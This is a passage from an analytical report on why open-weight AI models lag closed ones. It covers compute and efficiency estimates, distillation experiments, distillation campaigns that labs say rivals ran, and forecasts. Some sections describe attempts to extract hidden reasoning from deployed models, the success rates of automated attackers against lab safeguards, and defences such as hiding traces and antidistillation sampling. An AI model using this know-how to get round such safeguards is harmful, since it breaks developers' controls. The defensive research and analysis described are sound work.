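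No published estimate fully solves this problem. According to Epoch AI, developers disclose too little about post-training compute for anyone to calculate a reliable trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper that pools several estimates, still bases its main measure of training efficiency on pre-training. By that measure, the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, an improvement of about 2.7 times a year. Ho guesses that the rate is about 10 times a year with post-training included, but thinks it could be anywhere from 2 to 50.

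### Methods that work better with more compute

So far, a better method has meant one that multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that for the most important improvements, the factor varies with the size of the training run. They trained small modern transformers and small LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run.

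They then removed the main improvements that researchers had made to the transformer since 2017, such as better ways of representing word order. The improvements made a modest difference that stayed about the same at every size tested.

Extending these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated the total improvement over the LSTM at 3,360-fold.

| Source of improvement | Factor at 2023 compute |
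|---|---|
| Change from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| DeepMind's 2022 finding on balancing model size and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else they could account for | 2.6 |

The first two make up 88% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, and both grow with compute. By this estimate, a lab that had kept all the other improvements secret would have been only 2.6 times as efficient as its rivals. That fits the idea that small architectural tricks don't keep a lab far ahead. But the estimate leaves out better data, reinforcement learning and methods that stop large training runs from failing, which are probably among the most valuable things closed labs know.

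#### What this means for a lab with less compute

A method of this kind can widen a lead even after it leaks, and estimates from Gundlach and colleagues suggest by how much. They estimate a total improvement of about 20-fold for a training run of 10¹⁶ operations and 3,360-fold for one of 1.3 × 10²². On average, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the improvement by about 2.3.

A leader that trains with 1.3 × 10²² operations gets a 3,360-fold improvement from the new methods, while a follower with a tenth as much compute gets an improvement of about 1,450-fold. Their tenfold difference in compute therefore produces a gap between their models as large as a 23-fold difference would have produced with LSTMs.

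A new method could also help small runs more than large ones. The result depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the study extends its trends across about five orders of magnitude. Even so, the finding suggests one way that having more compute could help a lab keep a valuable method secret. If the method looks ordinary in small experiments and becomes valuable only in large ones, a poorer lab might test it and discard it.

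It also means that a lab can appear to be inventing better methods when it is only using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but would show no improvement after the initial doubling compared with ordinary transformers. Rising efficiency at a closed lab is therefore weak evidence that it is accumulating secret methods.

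### How large is the compute gap?

Epoch AI has published estimates of training compute for some recent models, along with their scores on its capabilities index.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
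| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, the best open-weight model in the table. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much as K2.5 and scored slightly lower, though K2.5 had the advantage of coming out six months later. Grok 4 also used more than seven times as much as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. If these estimates are roughly right, compute is a poor predictor of which leading model is best, even though it explains most of the progress over several years.

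Most closed models from 2026 have no public estimate of training compute. Open-weight developers have moved to larger runs. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens (an illustrative figure), training its 104 billion active parameters would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly three times as many as K2.5 and close to GPT-4.

The compute gap between whole companies also matters, because labs use most of their research compute for experiments. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on research and training compute at $4.1 billion. MiniMax spent $0.14 billion in nine months and Zhipu $0.18 billion in six. At annual rates, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Zhipu.

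American labs have grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, including the cost of serving customers, and this spending is growing fourfold a year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Equally good figures for Chinese labs don't exist. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only five American developers so far. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

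Not all open-weight developers are short of compute. Meta's AI lab, which makes Muse Spark Open, had the equivalent of about a million H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had 1.7 million and Anthropic 1.2 million.

#### How long a lag should the compute gap cause?

A rough calculation connects these figures to the measured lag. Suppose capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, and everyone uses equally good methods at any given time. If the product grows by a factor of *G* each year, a lab with one *k*th of the leader's compute should be behind by

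12 × log *k*/log *G* months

The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Multiplying this by efficiency gains of 2.7-fold a year gives a *G* of about 11, so a tenfold compute gap causes a lag of 11.5 months. If efficiency instead improves 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, *G* is 41 and the lag is about 7.4 months.

The actual lag is four to six months on Epoch AI's index and eight to ten months on private tests. A tenfold gap in compute is therefore enough to explain all of the lag without any secret methods, and on the public measurements open teams are closer than that gap would predict. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert calls it surprising that the best closed models haven't pulled further ahead given the difference in compute.

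The calculation doesn't rule out valuable secret methods at closed labs. If they do have them, the expected lag is even longer, and open teams must be making up more of it in some other way. Open teams could have good methods of their own, or could be getting some of the closed labs' capability through distillation, in which case the compute that produced it is counted in the closed labs' compute budgets rather than the open teams'.

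## Training on a rival's outputs: experiments and observed campaigns

Distillation could help explain how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay only a few months behind. Experiments show fairly clearly what one model can learn from another, but it is much less clear how much distillation has helped the leading open-weight developers, because most of the evidence about them comes from the companies accusing them of it.

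### How distillation works

A developer first chooses prompts, such as math problems or programs with bugs. A stronger model, called the teacher, responds to each prompt. The developer discards bad responses, such as those with wrong final answers, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can target specific skills through its choice of prompts (CNAS, 2026).

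The training step is the same as in pre-training, except that the text comes from the teacher. If the teacher responded to a prompt *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the training procedure adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. Someone who has the teacher's weights can do this more efficiently. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 70% and another 30%, they can read off both numbers and train the student to match them. A closed lab's rival usually sees only the token that the teacher picked, so it needs many responses to learn the same proportions.

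Distillation often takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning takes about 1,000 attempts to produce one success to learn from. In distillation, a teacher model that can already solve the problem supplies a worked solution immediately, and the student model learns from every token of it.

The teacher's responses don't show how it acquired its ability. A student trained on R1's reasoning traces can learn to check its work, but the traces contain nothing about DeepSeek's algorithm, its settings or the experiments that failed. The student's developer gets most of the teacher's ability but needs its own training method to go much further.

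A follower can also ask the teacher to grade answers or write practice tasks, and use the results in its own reinforcement learning. The grades and tasks are working substitutes for the scoring systems and training environments that closed labs keep secret, so the follower may no longer need to know how those were built.

### What students learned in experiments

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models improved little or not at all on tests of knowledge and reasoning, because they had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style.

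On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. But when Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate questions and answers similar to those in the test, a student trained on them scored 27. So even in 2023, a student could learn a narrow skill from a teacher, although it could not pick up the teacher's general ability from a broad mixture of conversations.

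Those students learned from fairly short answers. In January 2025, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek published a test with long reasoning traces. They used R1's training process to produce about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, and trained several existing open-weight models on them without applying reinforcement learning to these students. The table shows the students built from Alibaba's Qwen models.

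| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The largest student kept 91% of R1's AIME score with about a twentieth of its parameters, and the smallest kept 36%. On GPQA, the smallest student scored only a little above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options. Size is less of a problem for a company like Moonshot, whose models are larger than R1.

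DeepSeek got the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to only 47% on the AIME using reinforcement learning without a teacher, and the DAPO team reached 50% with an improved recipe. A small team with access to R1's traces would therefore have done far better by training on them than by repeating R1's training at that scale. But DeepSeek had to train R1 before anyone could use its traces, and Guo and colleagues thought that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

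#### Full traces against summaries

R1's traces were public, whereas closed labs usually show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, OpenAI tested how much showing only summaries protects these labs. It gave programming and defensive security tasks to a teacher model of the same class as its GPT-6 Astra, then trained one copy of a student model on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another on the exact traces. It then gave both copies a small amount of reinforcement learning.

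The scores below, from two tests of hacking ability, come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Both student models could use up to about 520,000 weighted tokens per task.

| Test and stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
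| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The full traces helped in every row. But with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, scoring 18.0% against 13.6% for the student trained on full traces. This is probably because full traces teach a student to think at length, which is a handicap when it has to be brief.

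OpenAI concluded that hiding exact traces limits how much ability a rival can extract. But on SEC-bench Pro, training the student on full traces instead of summaries added 11.8 points before reinforcement learning, while a little reinforcement learning added 29.1 points to the student trained only on summaries. A rival that can do its own reinforcement learning may therefore lose some time without the traces, but it can still improve its model. The reported experiment used one student model in one field, and OpenAI says it is still testing other students and training procedures.

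#### What distillation could be worth in months

Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can make a follower's training several times as compute-efficient, but doesn't think it can replace the follower's own training environments. A gain on mathematics problems may not carry over to tasks that take an agent hours.

The compute-gap formula, which put a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute about 7.4 to 11.5 months behind, can also convert the efficiency gain from distillation into months. If distillation tripled that developer's efficiency (an illustrative value), it would save 3.5 to 5.5 months and leave a lag of about four to six months, which matches the lag on Epoch AI's index. A fivefold gain would leave a lag of only two to three and a half months. The match therefore depends on the size of the gain, which nobody has measured for a frontier model.

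### The campaigns that closed labs have reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of violating its terms of service by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Lab | Exchanges | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, and politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
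| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. If Anthropic is right about who was responsible, MiniMax valued the newest model's outputs enough to change its plans immediately.

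In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is about nine times the three labs' combined total in February. Anthropic has also accused Zhipu of distilling the cybersecurity skills of leading American models.

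The strongest models seem to have been harder to access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models. The other cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less capable.

Google and OpenAI report similar activity. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini. In a February memo to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying American models. Its most detailed case, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 30), was an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The activity began in the first week of July and peaked on July 24 and 25 with 16,000 requests. OpenAI did not say that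 all of these attempts worked.

OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 that same month, so reasoning that it collected in July would have come too late for most of K3's training but could have gone into K3.1 Pro, which appeared in October.

The US government has sided with the labs. In a joint advisory on September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said these companies had obtained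 billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

#### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek has denied deliberately training V3, the base model for R1, on OpenAI's outputs. In material that accompanied the Nature version of its R1 paper, the company said it had pre-trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not intentionally added synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

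That explanation is plausible, since people have posted a huge amount of AI-generated text online since 2022. Closed labs can't prevent this kind of distillation, because their own customers publish the outputs. But DeepSeek's statement was about a model from 2024, so it doesn't address the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported later, or the other companies' behaviour.

#### How large were these campaigns?

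It is hard to judge from the number of exchanges how much they helped. DeepSeek had 150,000, less than a fifth as many as the 800,000 examples it used to train the R1 students. At 5,000 tokens each (an illustrative figure), the exchanges would total 750 million tokens, a tiny amount next to the trillions in a pre-training run. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges and Alibaba's 151 million look far more significant.

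However, each exchange may be just one step in a longer job. An agent that repairs a program might call the model 100 times before it finishes. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected about 130,000 complete jobs and Alibaba about 1.5 million. These would still be large post-training datasets if the companies trained on most of them, but some exchanges may have been tests or ordinary work by the companies' engineers.

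The ranking of open-weight models doesn't follow the size of their developers' campaigns either. Anthropic attributed 44 times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot has the strongest open-weight model. This is only weak evidence against the importance of distillation, because the counts cover different months and only one of the teachers, and because a few well-chosen examples can improve a model more than many ordinary ones. Still, the comparison suggests that something other than the volume of copied data separates the best Chinese lab from the rest.

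Nobody outside the closed labs can check the attributions, because they rest on the labs' own records. The labs can see what a rival requested but usually not what it did with the responses. A watermark might help show whether the rival trained on them. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) studied ways to rewrite a teacher model's reasoning so that it carries a hidden mark that investigators could later look for in a student model. Finding the mark in a downloadable model would be much better evidence of distillation than a count of requests.

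### How well the defences work

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's more specific claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller.

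OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that had the same information as an outside user and could adapt to the model's responses. Attempts to obtain the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17. For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) also reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

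These are large improvements on an internal test, but real attackers may find approaches that the test didn't include. They can also try many times. If each of 16,000 attempts had an independent 54% chance of success, about 8,640 would succeed, compared with about 32 at a 0.2% chance.

Cutting a student model's training data by 99% may not remove 99% of the benefit. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen student with 32 billion parameters on reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The student scored 53.3% on the AIME after training on 59,000 traces and 50.0% after training on 1,000 carefully selected ones, so a 98% cut in data lowered its score by one problem out of 30. With 1,000 traces picked at random, it scored 36.7%.

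A distiller that can still choose what it collects might therefore lose less than Anthropic's figure suggests. But a base model may need only a few examples to bring out mathematics it already learned in pre-training. Unfamiliar skills, such as running a long software project, probably require many more examples, and Anthropic says its rivals were after those skills.

#### The cost of hiding reasoning

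The companies' restrictions also burden ordinary customers. Anthropic says that it blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but also that it charges for blocked requests and has asked some developers to change their software. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI gave no figure for wrongly blocked requests. OpenAI's new restrictions can make some existing programs slower and more expensive to run until their developers adapt them.

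O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. The first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears in its reasoning, and a customer who can't read it may notice only after the agent has done damage. Closed labs therefore have a commercial reason to show more reasoning than they would like, and a rival that publishes its weights can offer full traces as an advantage.

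Researchers have looked for a compromise in which customers see a trace that is useless for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher picks each token. Normally it picks a token with a probability that depends on its own score for that token. Their method picks it with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*/*τ* + *λΔ*)

where *p* is the teacher's usual probability, *τ* controls how random its choices are, and *Δ* estimates how much a student would suffer from training on that token. With *λ* = 0 the teacher behaves normally. A larger *λ* makes the trace worse training material, but if it is too large the teacher's own answers suffer as well. Savani and colleagues report a large loss for students at little cost to the teacher. A trace altered in this way might be less helpful to a customer who reads it to find out what an agent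 is doing.

#### Leaks through other open models

The defences also have to work against every open-weight developer. If one of them obtains good reasoning data and trains a model on it, anyone can download that model, run it and collect its full traces. Other teams can then train their own models on those traces without querying the closed lab's model. Each round of copying probably loses some quality, as it did for DeepSeek's smaller student models, but closed labs cannot monitor or block it.

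### How much does distillation matter?

Anthropic says that Chinese labs' apparently rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. CNAS likewise treats distillation as one of three main ways to catch up, alongside getting more computing power and industrial espionage. On this view, the short lag is misleading, because followers reach each new level quickly by training on a closed model's outputs and would fall further behind if they could no longer do so.

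The timing of MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model supports this view. So do DeepSeek's own experiments, in which student models gained far more from training on a teacher model's outputs than from reinforcement learning. Open models also lag closed ones by less than you would expect from the gap in compute.

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, disagrees about the size of the effect. He accepts that distillation can produce "massive performance boosts" when a lab has not yet built its own training process for a skill, but says the benefits vary greatly between skills. He thinks most distillation is routine work in which a developer uses a model to clean and refine data it already has, which several companies' models could do. He judges the likely impact of the three February campaigns to be very mixed.

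Lambert also objects to treating distillation as unique to China. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he argues that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have probably distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree, and he thinks xAI has too. If he is right, distillation can't by itself explain why Moonshot is so far ahead of other open-weight developers. He does distinguish ordinary distillation from attempts to obtain reasoning that a company has chosen to hide. He considers those attempts wrong, and they give a lab data that its more cautious competitors lack.

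Both sides have something at stake. Anthropic favours strict controls on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. Lambert has spent years building open models, whose reputation suffers if people think they are copies.

Neither side thinks distillation makes computing power unnecessary. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, says that a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on how much compute the developer has for training. Anthropic also says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company is building up its chips and data centres as its moat, or lasting protection against competitors, Semafor reports. He was mainly talking about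 price, but rivals also can't copy hardware from a model's answers.

The experiments fit Lambert's account better than the strongest version of the labs' claim. In OpenAI's own test, a student model trained only on summaries gained more from a little reinforcement learning than it would have from the full traces. Distillation seems to give a follower a good starting point in a new skill, which could easily save a few months. It doesn't replace a strong base model and a working reinforcement learning system, and a lab that has both could probably reach the same skill later without a teacher model.

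#### What should happen to the lag now

If the new defences work as well as Anthropic and OpenAI report, they will test the two views. If distillation triples open teams' efficiency and the defences remove that benefit completely, the lag should eventually grow by 3.5 to 5.5 months, from an average of four months on Epoch AI's index in early 2026 to about eight to ten. If Lambert is right, the overall lag should change little, though open models might fall further behind on skills that closed labs have only just developed, until open teams build their own training for them.

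Neither change would happen quickly. If open teams progressed only three quarters as fast as the frontier without rivals' outputs to train on, their lag would take 16 months to grow by four months. Even if open models stopped improving altogether, the lag would take four months to grow that much.

The models released since October came too soon to show the effect of the new defences. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 11 days after Anthropic described its defences and almost four weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Moonshot must have collected nearly all of the model's training data before either event, so its 64-day lag reflects the old conditions. Amazon released Ergo two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra, which is also far too little time to train a large model. Developers can keep using responses they have already stored, although these will become less valuable as the closed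 models that produced them fall behind the frontier.

The first useful evidence should come from models whose developers began post-training after November, probably those released from spring 2027 onwards. A longer lag could still have other causes, such as faster growth in the closed labs' computing power. Comparing skills would help separate the loss of distillation from these causes. Open teams can train models on mathematics using automatic checks, without a teacher model, so losing distillation should hurt them less there than in long agent tasks. A shortage of compute should hurt them in both.

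## What experts forecast, and what models kept in-house would change

People who study open models made most of their 2026 forecasts before closed labs tightened their defences against distillation in October. None of these forecasts depends on a lab keeping a method secret for years. The forecasters disagree about how fast open teams will copy each advance and how much copying helps a team with far less computing power.

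### Forecasts about the gap

SemiAnalysis is the most confident that secrets leak. Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever" and describe a cycle in which a closed lab pulls ahead with an advance, then other labs work out what it did and copy it. The catch-up time they measured was most recently 4.8 months. If it halved again, open teams would match the next new kind of model in about two and a half months. That is still longer than the 51 days between closed releases, so the closed labs would probably have something newer by then.

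Nathan Lambert expects a longer delay. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), he put the gap at about six months and thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. He told the newsletter Turing Post the same month that there was no reason to expect open models to catch up. He thinks Chinese labs have comparable talent but much less compute and less money for data, and that resources usually decide the outcome.

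Lambert sees frontier research as an accumulation of improvements, which helps explain why leaks don't worry him much. He describes labs adding a useful dataset, filtering it better, then making it ten times bigger, while other engineers speed up the training code. If 40 changes each made the code 3.5% faster, together they would make it about four times as fast. A rival could learn about any one of them and still be far behind. Money would do more than secrecy to sustain this lead.

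In a list of bets published in Interconnects in April, Lambert expected open models to keep up on established benchmarks but not in every area. He thought closed labs would have their clearest advantage in work that people do with agents such as Claude Code and Codex, because the labs can learn from how customers use them. He also thought Chinese open-weight labs might have trouble raising money by late 2026, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later. It is too early to judge that bet. Moonshot had more customers than it could serve in July, but it could still be unprofitable.

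Whether Lambert's six-to-nine-month forecast was right depends on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on Raschka's index, a much smaller gap than he forecast. The US government's evaluators put the two Chinese models they tested in spring and summer six and eight months behind, and private benchmarks suggested eight to ten months. Lambert had already said in February that public tests were easier to overfit and that a popular index was probably missing part of the frontier, which could explain the smaller gap on Raschka's index.

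Epoch AI argued in April that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. It considered whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Only invention could put such a lab in front. A poorer lab has some advantage there, because it has a strong reason to try risky ideas that save compute, while a failed experiment on a huge training run costs a rich lab much more. But rich labs can run more experiments and pay more for researchers, so Epoch AI thought they would probably innovate at least as fast. It didn't expect copying or distillation to close the rest of the gap.

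Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and China's difficulty in making enough chips. It quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu, who had said the gap might be "actually widening". The score gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index then fell from an average of 8 points in early 2026 to 5 in September. That is weak evidence against Tang's view, because he was comparing countries and may have meant abilities that the index doesn't cover.

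#### An older forecast that relied on secrecy

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected secrets to matter much more. He argued that open projects had been able to compete because the leading labs published their methods. Now that labs were keeping their key ideas private, he expected their approaches to diverge and open source to have a much harder time competing.

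Aschenbrenner was right about the secrecy, but DeepSeek still matched o1 in 130 days, and the average lag on Epoch AI's index has stayed at about three to four months. He also warned that the labs' security was too weak to protect their secrets from China, so fast copying would not have surprised him. But better security would probably have made little difference to R1, since DeepSeek seems to have mostly rediscovered the method.

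#### The forecast for December 3

The most precise forecast, made partly as a joke, came in June 2026 from *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). For each month, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, took the best open-weight model and measured how long ago closed models had reached its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and he fitted a straight line to it that would reach zero around December 3.

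Dborin then repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks from the same testing firm. The average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. In coding it had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other tests it had grown moderately. His main point was that a forecaster could find either a shrinking or a growing lag by choosing the benchmark.

The lag had not reached zero by December 3, the predicted date. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on that day. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index from Dborin's, so the 93 days isn't an exact measure of the forecast's error. But the best closed model was ahead of the best open-weight one on both Artificial Analysis indexes with recent scores available. Amazon released Ergo two days before the predicted date, but it was further behind than Kimi.

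The flat average was the better guide, although 93 days is also less than five months. The straight line was questionable from the start because copying takes time, so open teams would have to make the next advance themselves to catch up completely.

### Models that closed labs keep to themselves

All these forecasts compare open models with the closed models that the public can use. The strongest argument for a lasting gap is that closed labs could stop selling their best models and use them to do more research. Rivals would then have much less to copy, and the labs would make discoveries faster.

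Anthropic tried a mild version of this in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at hacking. Lambert (2026) described the reaction that week as a new wave of arguments against open weights. Critics assumed that someone would soon build an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, and worried that the world's computer systems would not be ready in time.

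The restriction was short, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on June 9. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated network attacks, with a lag of about five months. Open teams could therefore match some of a restricted model's most sensitive abilities, but the case doesn't show how they would have done if Anthropic had never released anything similar.

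Other models have stayed in-house. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one, Model 2, that Anthropic disclosed in August. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains as a normal part of research. The model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the gain was smaller than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

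By November the difference seemed to be larger. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and some at each company were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and don't say how many months ahead the models are, but some public evidence supports them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

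#### What a rival can still learn

Keeping a model in-house blocks some routes completely and leaves others almost untouched.

| Route | Lab sells the model | Lab keeps the model in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Studying its speed, price and answers | Possible | Blocked |
| Training on its outputs | Possible, but harder since October | Mostly blocked |
| Learning that a new ability exists | Immediate | Only when the lab announces results or somebody talks |
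| Hiring staff or talking to them | Possible | Possible |
| Buying training environments from the same suppliers | Possible | Possible |
| Stealing the code or weights | Possible | Possible |
| Making the same discovery independently | Possible | Possible |

Outputs can still leave the lab in two ways. The lab may publish some of them, as both companies did with their proofs. A few hundred finished proofs would be a small training set and lack the failed attempts that a reasoning trace would contain, but they show every other lab what a model can now do. The lab may also use the in-house model to produce training data for the models it sells. Those models would then gain some of the stronger model's ability, and a rival could distil it from them.

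Epoch AI considers losing the ability to distill from leading models a real limit on followers. Lambert thinks distillation has become less important as reinforcement learning has grown, because a model now improves more from its own attempts at tasks than from imitating another model's outputs. If he is right, keeping a model in-house holds rivals back less than it seems to.

### AI that speeds up AI research

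An unreleased model would matter far more if it helped its owner discover new methods. The best evidence on this comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic. It examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

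The estimate is very uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other labs' models. Models may also improve faster on tasks with clear answers than on messier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include unreleased models.

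Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is unusually direct evidence that a leading lab thinks it has secrets worth protecting. It doesn't show how long those secrets will last, and a company may redact a detail that its rivals already know.

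METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

#### Can AI models choose good experiments?

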